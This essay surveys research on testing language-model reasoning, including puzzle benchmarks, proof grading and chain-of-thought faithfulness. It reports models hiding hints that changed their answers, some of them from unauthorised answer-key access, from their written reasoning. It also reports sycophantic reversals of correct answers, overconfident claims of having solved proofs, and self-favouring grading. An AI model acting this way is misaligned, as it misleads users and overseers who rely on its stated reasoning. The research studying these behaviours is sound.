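Epsilon can be 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer. Even if both measures are 0 on every puzzle in a test, the model might have stored the answers. If they are above 0, the model might still derive the right order every time but sometimes garble the name at the end. Højer, who argues that language models don't reason, accepts that the measures would show only how stable a model's output is.

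### Changing the problem

In a perturbation test, researchers change a problem in a way that shouldn't matter, or that makes it less familiar, and see whether accuracy falls. Mondorf and Plank survey many such tests, mostly on older models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Chen and colleagues ran a test that closely resembles the second row of the table. They gave ChatGPT, GPT-4, PaLM 2-L and Gemini Pro logic problems with the premises in a different order from the one the proof uses. The models had significant difficulty, although the order of the premises does not affect what follows from them. Shi and colleagues added irrelevant information to mathematical word problems and found that it could distract GPT-3.5 and a related model, especially if it shared words with the original problem. Stolfo and colleagues found that answers were also sensitive to changes in the numbers and in the framing of the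 story.

Wu and colleagues (2024) gave models an unfamiliar version of a familiar task: adding two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. In base 9, for example, a carry happens at 9, so 45 + 36 is 82 instead of 81. The models struggled with bases that are less common in training data. Mondorf and Plank cite this result alongside other evidence that models rely on memorization.

Memorization is only one possible explanation. Most adults would also be slower and less accurate in base 9, even though they know a general method for addition, because they have practised it in only one base. A model's specific mistakes would help distinguish between these explanations. A model that answers "81" has ignored the base, while one that answers "72" has used the right base but failed to carry.

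Other researchers generate new versions of a whole benchmark. GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) replaced the fixed questions of GSM8K with many controlled variants. Srivastava and colleagues wrote down the mathematical principle behind each problem in MATH, a harder benchmark, and used it to produce new problems. The models they tested performed inconsistently across versions that required the same reasoning. If a model does better on the published version of a benchmark than on new ones, its score on the published version partly reflects something other than the method the problems are supposed to test.

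### Contamination

Contamination is one likely source of such a gap. Nwadike and colleagues call it test-data contamination if a model has trained on the test questions or near copies of them, and task contamination if it has trained on other questions of the same type from the benchmark.

Changing the numbers or names in a question can reveal that a model has memorised the answer. This is much less useful for detecting task contamination, where a model has practised on many similar problems, because those problems already had different numbers. To find out how well the model's method generalises, researchers need less familiar kinds of problem, but it is hard to be sure which kinds are less familiar to a model trained on much of the internet.

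Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *The Illusion of Thinking* when they compared reasoning models with standard versions of the same models, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Both models in each pair could use the same total number of tokens, so the standard model could make more attempts. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. On MATH-500, a selection of competition problems, the standard models did about as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 AIME and further ahead on the 2025 AIME.

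People scored higher on the 2025 competition than on the 2024 one, while the models scored lower. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning models showed a greater advantage on the newer problems because those problems were harder. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the 2024 problems may have been in the training data. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak, because people and models may not find the same problems difficult and each competition has few questions. They concluded that they needed tasks whose difficulty they could control, and turned to puzzles.

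### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best known of their four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks stands on one of three pegs, with the largest disk at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, it is enough to move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the other *n* − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

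$$M(n) = 2M(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 7 moves with three disks, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. The method stays the same, but each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

In Checker Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers must swap sides along a line with one empty space, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

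Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 responses of up to 64,000 tokens from each model at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models were more accurate. On larger ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero, usually at around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi.

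Two further findings seemed more damaging than the collapse itself. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, but began to write less close to the point of collapse, even though most were well below the token limit. Accuracy also collapsed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping included an algorithm for solving the puzzle, although Shojaee and colleagues expected following an algorithm to take much less work than finding one. They concluded that current methods may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

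The difficulty of a puzzle didn't depend only on the length of its solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model may have seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training. If so, the puzzles didn't fully avoid the problem of familiarity, which was the researchers' reason for using them.

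### Impossible crossings and long answers

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, pointed out an error in the first version of the study. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had tested such cases and counted every response as a failure, so a model that correctly recognised an impossible puzzle would have scored zero. Their revised version keeps only the cases with fewer than six pairs. They argue that their conclusion still holds because most models already failed with three pairs.

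*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases and ten attempts at each. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two. With a boat for four, it reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

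Getting 100 pairs across takes hardly any planning if the boat holds four. Two pairs can row over, one pair can row back, and the pattern can repeat until everyone is across, which takes 197 crossings. The results for three pairs matter more for the original dispute, because another reasoning model from the same year could solve a case that most of the models in *The Illusion of Thinking* failed.

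Lawsen also argues that models failed the Tower of Hanoi because the answers were too long. At about 10 tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or perhaps 13 disks. Someone who repeated the experiment saw a model write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But most models collapsed before nine disks, where the list of moves needs only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have.

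This doesn't fit the errors that Shojaee and colleagues found. The first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. A model that breaks off with "the pattern continues" may know how to go on, but an illegal move at move 40 is a mistake whatever the model would have done later. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the tests with more than 12 disks, where running out of space was a real concern.

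Lawsen's other experiment asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of the solution itself. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen calls the results preliminary because there were few trials. They show that the models could state the method, but the models could have recalled the program from training data, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. Shojaee and colleagues make this objection themselves. A model may therefore be able to write the program without being able to work out the method or carry out its steps.

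### Small errors in long solutions

A sudden collapse in accuracy doesn't require a sudden change in ability. Imagine a solver that makes each move correctly 99 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the tower, and can't correct its mistakes. It will complete the tower with probability

$$0.99^{\,2^n - 1}$$

The solver's chance of finishing the puzzle is about 73 per cent for five disks, 28 per cent for seven, 8 per cent for eight and 0.003 per cent for ten. Anyone who checked only whether it finished would see it collapse at about eight disks, as the models did.

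Some of a model's mistakes might come from the random choice of tokens. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by having DeepSeek-R1 always produce the most likely token. It still collapsed at eight disks, whereas with random choice it solved 18.2 per cent of attempts at eight disks and collapsed at nine. So random choice doesn't explain the collapse, though the model's most likely token may itself be wrong.

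Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose an explanation for such errors. When many similar tokens are in the text, attention gives slightly wrong weights to them, and these small errors add up. The model produces a wrong token once the total error passes a threshold. Raju and Netrapalli found that independent errors at a constant rate, as in the 99 per cent example, fit their data badly. They assume instead that the errors are related and that their typical size grows in proportion to the length of the task, *c*. The probability of a completely correct answer is then

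$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)} \int_0^{q/(2rc^2)} t^{\,q/2 - 1} e^{-t}\, dt$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, *r* is a noise rate, and *q* is roughly the number of ways in which the model could plausibly go wrong. If *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

With a noise rate of 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100 per cent for 30 moves, 63 per cent for 100 and about 11 per cent for 300. Again, accuracy drops steeply even though the solver stays the same.

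Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including addition, reversing lists and the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they labelled ten disks in random order so that a memorised list of moves would be useless. They also gave the models a simple rule for choosing which disk to move: write the move number in binary, find the last 1, and count its position from the right. Move 4, for example, is 100 in binary. Its last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves.

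The models' accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves increased, and it closely followed the formula. Raju and Netrapalli attribute the collapse to accumulated small errors rather than a failure of reasoning. The fit supports the claim that errors accumulate, but it is indirect evidence about attention, since they didn't look inside the models and other causes could produce a similar curve. The formula failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It worked once the prompt forced the model to use one method, which suggests that the model had been switching methods depending on the length of the numbers.

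Whether reasoning failed depends on what counts as reasoning. If it means finding a method, this test does not measure it, because the prompt supplies the method. If it means applying rules exactly, as it does for Lawrence and Maasch, then even small errors in following a simple rule are failures of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli could therefore agree with Shojaee and colleagues about which moves were wrong and still disagree about whether those moves show a failure of reasoning.

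### Solving the tower one move at a time

If errors build up over a long text, dividing the task into short pieces should help. The evidence on this is mixed. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials for each tower size from three to ten disks, and the model still began to fail at around eight. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. The pair struggled from four disks on, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules or getting closer to a solution. So the length of each answer can't have been the only problem.

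Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided the task much further. Their system, MAKER, solved the tower with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model. Each request gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned one move and the position after it. The system repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong.

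Voting makes an enormous difference. If a model gives the right answer with probability *p* and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer wins by *k* votes with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, voting picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves correctly is about 99.9 per cent. Without voting, it would be practically zero. The calculation assumes that the model doesn't keep making the same mistake on the same move. That was mostly true, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

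Meyerson and colleagues also found that the model's error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. This is evidence against the idea that a ten-disk tower requires a kind of reasoning that a five-disk tower doesn't, at least once the solver has the strategy. But it doesn't show that the model could have found the strategy, and the model didn't solve the whole puzzle by itself. An ordinary program kept track of the position, counted the votes and selected the next question. Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing the ability to carry out instructions, separately from the insight needed to come up with them.

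These experiments used models from 2025, so the size at which they failed may not apply to other models. The more lasting lesson is that what a failure shows depends on the claim being tested. Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* argues that "individual failures cannot be a proof of absence", and that small, contained problems are the way to find out whether models can reason at all. This is right about whether a model ever reasons, since someone who fails a long division may still reason well about ages. But a failure at eight disks is enough to refute the claim that a model can follow a given procedure reliably at any length.

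### What should a benchmark say about its score?

Researchers disagree about the Tower of Hanoi's construct validity, which is whether it measures the property it is meant to measure. Psychologists have long faced this problem because they cannot observe properties such as intelligence directly. Lawrence and Maasch want AI researchers to give an operational definition of reasoning and explain why they think their test fits it. They cite a position paper by Wallach and colleagues (2025), whose title describes the evaluation of generative AI as "a social science measurement challenge".

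Lawrence and Maasch see three main risks in current tests of reasoning. Many treat right answers as if they were the process that produced them. Others rely on written reasoning that may not reflect that process. And many don't take into account how much a model has practised on similar problems. Their checklist for research on reasoning asks researchers to address these risks openly. For a benchmark, the most important requests are to:

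- define reasoning for the type of problem in question, as a process distinct from its output;
- identify the rules, beliefs and evidence involved, or explain why one of them is missing;
- explain what counts as a task and why success at it is evidence of that process;
- say whether and how anyone checks the intermediate steps;
- measure the quality of the process as well as the quality of the output.

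A benchmark of age puzzles could meet the first three requests fairly easily. Its designers might define reasoning as combining statements about age by transitivity, with the rules, beliefs and evidence described earlier. To justify the tasks, they would list the shortcuts they wanted to rule out and, for each one, include puzzles where it gives a wrong answer. They should also report accuracy for each kind of puzzle, because a single score can hide a model's use of a shortcut.

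Lawrence and Maasch's last request, that researchers assess the process itself, is harder to meet with final answers alone, although carefully chosen variants can rule out particular procedures. The request is sensible for anyone who claims that a model reasons validly, but it is too much to ask of someone who claims only that a model solves age puzzles in a wide range of wordings. A benchmark can be useful for testing that narrower claim even if it provides no evidence about reasoning.

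The arguments over *The Illusion of Thinking* suggest some additions to the checklist. Benchmark designers should confirm that every problem has a solution, or give models credit for recognising when one doesn't. They should also state how long an answer may be, whether the model may write and run programs, and whether the prompt includes a method. A later study, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), avoids unsolvable problems by using only the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution, and avoids overlong answers by stopping at eight disks.

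Shojaee and colleagues say they wanted to assess whether models can understand problems, explore possible solutions and carry out logical steps. A score of zero on the ten-disk tower could result from a failure at any of these. Comparing results with and without the algorithm is more informative, because a model given the algorithm only has to understand and follow it, not find a solution. *LEAD* (2026), a study of the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, gives models the best strategy and asks them for each move and the resulting position. Their answers then show whether a model chose the wrong move or chose the right one and then lost track of where the disks were.

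## What can be learned from reading the written steps?

Written steps give an evaluator more to check than a final answer does. A teacher marking a pupil's working can find the line where it goes wrong without knowing whether the pupil solved the problem or copied from a friend. Similarly, an evaluator can check a model's written reasoning for step validity, which means that every step follows from what precedes it, without knowing whether the text is faithful, which means that the steps led the model to its answer.

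Nwadike and colleagues also want the steps to be consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They prefer mechanical checks, such as redoing the arithmetic, and treat a judge's opinion as weaker evidence.

### Valid steps that lead nowhere

Ordinary prose is hard to check mechanically. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, got around this by controlling the language of the problems. Their program generated a few categories, such as cats and carnivores, and a proof about them, then turned both into simple English. Eight worked examples in the prompt led the model to write in the same style, so a parser could translate its sentences back into logic. Saparov and He then scored each step on three properties:

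- **Validity:** the step follows from earlier statements.
- **Atomicity:** it takes exactly one application of a rule.
- **Utility:** it belongs to the proof of the goal.

Suppose the premises are "Fae is a cat", "Cats are carnivores", "Carnivores are not herbivorous" and "Carnivores are mammals", and the goal is to prove that Fae is not herbivorous. A model might write:

1. Fae is a carnivore.
2. Fae is a mammal.
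3. Fae is not herbivorous.

Every step is valid and atomic, but step 2 is useless because step 3 follows from step 1 without it. Saparov and He call such a step misleading. If the model had left out step 1, "Fae is a mammal" would still be valid but no longer atomic.

"Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners" tested versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, OpenAI models from 2022 and earlier, and only the largest InstructGPT model did better than chance. On five-step problems with made-up words such as "wumpus", 93.2 per cent of that model's steps were valid under the one inference rule used in the examples. Yet when a proof failed, the first departure from the correct proof was usually a valid step that led away from the intended conclusion. When the premises came in the reverse of the order that the proof needed, accuracy on five-step problems fell to chance. A score for validity alone would not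 have revealed this weakness in planning.

Utility is easy to score here only because each problem has a single known proof. Most mathematical problems have several, and a step that one proof doesn't need may be essential to another. Someone looking for a proof also has to try ideas that don't work, so a useless step isn't necessarily a mistake. InstructGPT went wrong because it often failed to return to the correct proof after such a step, and it became less likely to return the longer it spent away.

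Researchers still use these problems, for example to compare chain of thought with systems in which the model only translates the problem into logic and a separate program does the deduction (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026). The program can guarantee that the steps are valid, but not that the translation is right.

### Good answers and bad proofs

Scores for final answers and scores for written steps can differ greatly. The AIME requires only numerical answers, while the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), for which students qualify partly through the AIME, requires proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USAMO, testing most of the models within hours of the problems' release. Each model attempted each problem four times, and two experts marked every solution out of 7.

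The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Seven of the 11 models averaged 2 points or less, although leading models of the time matched top human competitors in contests with numerical answers. Part of the gap must come from the USAMO's harder problems. But the experts also found mistakes that an answer-only contest like the AIME might never expose, because a correct guess earns full marks there. Models called essential steps "trivial", or assumed that a pattern in a few small cases always held.

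The written steps can also be better than the final answer. On one problem, the model QwQ correctly deduced that all even numbers satisfy the condition, then gave only "2" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single boxed answer. Someone marking only the final answer would give QwQ no credit for the deduction.

The models almost always wrote that they had solved the problem. The notable exceptions were two attempts in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it could not produce a rigorous solution. Readers therefore could not tell from a confident tone whether a proof was sound.

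### Models that check steps

Expert marking is slow and expensive, so researchers train models to do it. These models, called step-level verifiers or process reward models, score each step. Researchers can train them on human labels, such as those in PRM800K, a large collection of judgements about individual steps in solutions to problems from the MATH dataset.

It takes less effort to have a model complete the solution several times from each step and count how often it reaches the right answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues point out in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) that this measures a step's potential. Potential is closer to utility than to validity. An invalid step may score well if the model usually recovers from it, and a valid step in a difficult proof may score badly because the model can't finish from there.

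Another option is to ask a general-purpose model to judge the whole solution. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of marking. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points out of 42, while the experts had given them 0.9. Its successor, o4-mini, came closer to the experts' marks but favoured solutions by OpenAI's models, giving them 41.3 per cent more points.

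Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, ran a more controlled test. They took correct solutions to the same six problems and planted errors in them that should cost a certain number of marks, which produced 48 solutions. They measured agreement between a model's marks and the experts' with

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{49}$$

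Here $O_{ij}$ is how often one marker gives *i* points and the other gives *j*, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the differences are squared, a four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Agreement between two human experts was 0.76. Every model's agreement with the experts stayed below 0.70, even with a correct solution and a marking scheme, and without them the best model reached only 0.53. When Ospanov and colleagues used two step-level verifiers to choose the best of 16 attempts at marking, agreement rose slightly for some models and fell for others. Having a model argue for every possible mark from 0 to 7 and then judge its own arguments helped more, raising Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 0.45 to 0.63.

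These figures come from only six problems, and planted errors may be harder or easier to find than the ones models make themselves. Still, the results are a reason for caution about any study that relies solely on one model's judgment to show that another model's steps are valid.

### Formal proof checkers

Steps written for a formal proof checker can be judged without relying on opinion. Lean, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates to 2013, is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. To prove in Lean that Ann is older than Cara, someone would have to state that "older than" is transitive. A human reader would supply this premise without noticing, but Lean would reject the proof without it.

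This strictness makes Lean a poor tool for giving partial credit. Petrov and colleagues observe that a minor error can make it reject an otherwise correct proof. Lean also can't check arguments that haven't been translated into its language, which rules out most everyday reasoning.

Even when Lean accepts a proof, people have to check what it proves. Lean takes for granted the definitions and axioms it is given. If someone added the axiom "The first person named is the oldest", Lean would accept a proof that Ben is oldest whenever the puzzle named him first. A thread in the Zulip Chat Archive, where Lean users discuss their work, contains an example of what can go wrong in an attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Its author admitted to having misunderstood how Lean handles the inputs for which a function makes sense, then posted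 a new version, described as free of axioms and placeholders, and as proving the hypothesis instead of just defining it.

It helps if the statement comes from someone other than the person proving it. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already written a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib, Lean's shared library.

AI systems have become much better at writing proofs since Petrov and colleagues' test in early 2025. Google DeepMind announced in July 2025 that a version of Gemini had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an announcement cited in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). According to a timeline published by Lean, another system, AxiomProver, solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, a university competition, during the competition itself. In September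 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company had formulated its results fully in Lean.

Lean checks validity but not utility, so it accepts a valid proof full of unnecessary steps as well as a short one. A systematic derivation and a series of lucky guesses would also get the same result if they ended in the same text. Lean therefore establishes something like Lawrence and Maasch's process validity for the lines of the finished proof, but not for the computation that produced them. Establishing it for the computation would require evidence about how the system found the proof.

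### Counting moves

Written reasoning may record some of the search for an answer as well as the answer itself. Researchers study this by counting behaviours such as verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining. These labels describe what a step seems to be for, not whether it is right. For example, "30 + 3 is 34, which isn't 32" counts as verification even though the arithmetic is wrong.

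The counts depend on how researchers define the moves. *Your thoughts tell who you are* defines verification as systematically checking each step of a solution, while in *Apriel-Reasoner*, checking a single result is enough. A model could therefore seem to verify its work often in one study and rarely in another, even if it wrote the same steps in both.

Gandhi and colleagues used the four moves to explain why some models benefit more from reinforcement learning than others. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the number game Countdown. Both played it poorly at first. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the problems and Llama about 30 per cent. Before training, Qwen had made all four moves more often than Llama. They suspected that this mattered because reinforcement learning can only strengthen moves that a model already makes.

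To test the idea, they first trained Llama on examples of Claude 3.5 Sonnet making particular moves. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen or better. When the examples contained empty reasoning, or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama scored only about 30 to 35 per cent, so the improvement didn't come just from writing more. When the examples contained all four moves, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened the other two.

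Surprisingly, Llama improved just as much when every example ended in a wrong answer, as long as the examples contained the moves. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the moves matter more than correct answers.

Step validity may still matter. A wrong solution can contain many valid steps, since a failed Countdown attempt can consist entirely of correct sums that never reach the target. The later reinforcement learning also rewarded right answers, so Llama had a chance to unlearn faulty patterns. The result shows that a model can learn how to search from examples in which the search fails.

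Countdown is a narrow game, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general material. They selected mathematical web pages rich in the four moves, rewrote them as questions with reasoning and answers, and trained Llama on them. After reinforcement learning, this Llama again matched Qwen, while a version trained on pages with few of the moves improved only slightly. The experiments are good evidence that the moves help small models learn, but they don't show that any particular use of a move is helpful.

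In one model's response to a geometry problem, Du and colleagues found two sentences that illustrate the difference. The model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both look like self-checks. Du and colleagues had the model continue many times from just before and just after each one. The first sentence made no difference to how often the model reached the response's final answer, which was correct. The second raised the rate from about 52 to 94 per cent, because it led the model to find a wrong sign. Other models did poorly when asked to pick out such important steps from the text alone. Training improved them considerably on responses with wrong answers, but much less on responses with right ones.

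### Do changes of approach help?

When a model writes "Wait, let's re-evaluate" and changes its approach, it looks like a moment of insight. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) examined more than a million responses to see whether such changes lead to better answers. They trained small Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way. They then used GPT-4o to look for places where a model abandoned one approach for another.

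D'Aliberti and Ribeiro found shifts in only 6.31 per cent of responses. For the smallest model, 2.57 per cent of responses with a shift were right, compared with 16.44 per cent of those without one. This comparison is misleading because about five-sixths of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. In mathematics alone, the figures were 14.4 and 32.7 per cent. When the researchers compared responses to the same problem, a shift went with a drop in accuracy of about 8 percentage points.

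The paper describes shifts as generally harmful, but its data don't establish that. A model may change its approach because the current one is failing. If so, responses with shifts would be less accurate even if every shift improved the model's chances. The results do count against treating "Wait" as a sign that a model is about to get the answer right, at least for models of this size.

### Challenging the answer

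An evaluator can also test how a model responds when prompted to reconsider. In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023), Boshi Wang and colleagues took questions that ChatGPT had answered correctly and had a simulated user argue for a wrong answer. ChatGPT often gave up its correct conclusion, even when the argument against it was absurd. Writing a valid solution therefore did not guarantee that the model would stand by it.

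d'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran a related test without an opposing argument. After the smallest model had answered a problem, they asked it again and added, "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." In mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. The model changed 50,574 wrong answers to right ones, but also 23,500 right answers to wrong ones.

About 23 per cent of the wrong answers became right, and about the same proportion of the right answers became wrong. Accuracy improved because the model started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. If these proportions stayed the same, the prompt would make a model less accurate whenever it was already right more than half the time. The gains were larger on responses where the model's next-token probabilities showed more uncertainty, so it may be better to use the prompt only for those.

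Neither experiment tests whether a model can tell a good objection from a bad one. In the age puzzle, a model that can do this would switch from "Ann" to "Ben" if the tester corrected a premise, but not if the tester objected that Ben's name comes up twice.

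## Do the written steps produce the answer?

A model can write a sound argument for "Ann" and still have reached "Ann" in some other way. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) similarly call a text faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Nwadike and colleagues separate faithfulness from validity, because a text can show exactly what a model relied on and still be wrong.

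Suppose a user adds "I think it's Ann" to the original age puzzle and the model answers "Ann". Any of the following could have happened.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid steps** | The model writes "Ann is older than Ben, and Ben is older than Cara, so Ann is older than Cara", and uses this result to answer. | The model writes the same sentence, but answers "Ann" because the user suggested it. |
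| **Invalid steps** | The model writes "Ann comes first in the puzzle, so she is the oldest", and it did pick the first name. | The model writes "Ann comes first in the puzzle, so she is the oldest", but answers "Ann" because the user suggested it. |

Both cells in a row contain the same text, so a reader can tell the rows apart but not the columns. To distinguish the columns, researchers have to change something and see what happens to the answer.

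Their tests involve two requirements that people often merge. The text must mention every influence on the answer, and it must itself affect the answer. A model can meet either requirement without the other. Suppose the user suggests "Ann" and the model settles on that answer at once, then writes "The user suggests Ann, and the premises agree". It has mentioned the influence, but deleting the sentence wouldn't change the answer. If the user suggests "Ben" instead, the model might construct a bad argument for Ben and answer "Ben" because of it. The text then affects the answer but doesn't mention the user's suggestion.

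### Hints that the text leaves out

Hint tests check whether a model's written reasoning mentions something that influenced its answer. Researchers ask a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and look at the cases where the model switches to that answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Turpin's team biased the prompt, for example by attributing an answer to an expert or by giving worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. The biases changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

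Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. The texts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Even so, Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training.

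Young repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another claimed that the model itself had given it in an earlier conversation. Others presented it as part of the question's metadata, as what an automatic grader expected, or as the result of unauthorised access to the answer key. The sixth kind of hint added no text but moved the target answer to the first position. The measure was

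$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{cases where the hint changed the answer and the text acknowledged it}}{\text{cases where the hint changed the answer}}$$

Young calculated it in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program searched the text for telltale words and passed the remaining cases to three other models. The table gives the results for six of the 12 models.

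| Model | Rate with word search and three judges (%) | Rate with one judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 models on one measure and seventh on the other. DeepSeek-R1's rate is about twice what Chen and colleagues reported, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient or the model had changed. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single percentage unless they also know how the hints were worded and what counted as a mention.

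Models acknowledged some kinds of hint far more often than others. By the single judge's count, they acknowledged the hint in 35.5 per cent of cases when it was a supposed earlier answer, 53.9 per cent when it was attributed to a professor, and 79.4 per cent when it was an unauthorised answer key. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Perhaps models learn to comment on what people would find remarkable, and people would find an unauthorised answer key more remarkable than a correct tip.

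A simple word search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young describes this difference as suppression, but a short response to a multiple-choice question would leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

The tests also count some cases in which the hint may have had no effect. If a model is unsure and its answer varies between attempts, it will sometimes choose the hinted option by chance, and there would then be no influence to mention in the text.

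### How an unmentioned hint can act through the text

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests do not distinguish an unfaithful text from an incomplete one. A network's computation is spread over many parts at once, so any account of it in a few sentences must omit something. They first reproduced the usual result, finding that in three small models from the Llama and Gemma families, at least 80 per cent of the texts did not mention a hint that had changed the answer.

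They then had the models answer each question many times, kept only the responses that gave the hinted answer, and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* texts would mention the hint. With a hint from a professor, this chance reached almost 0.9 for the Gemma model at *k* = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. It hardly rose for hints in the metadata or for black squares that marked the answer.

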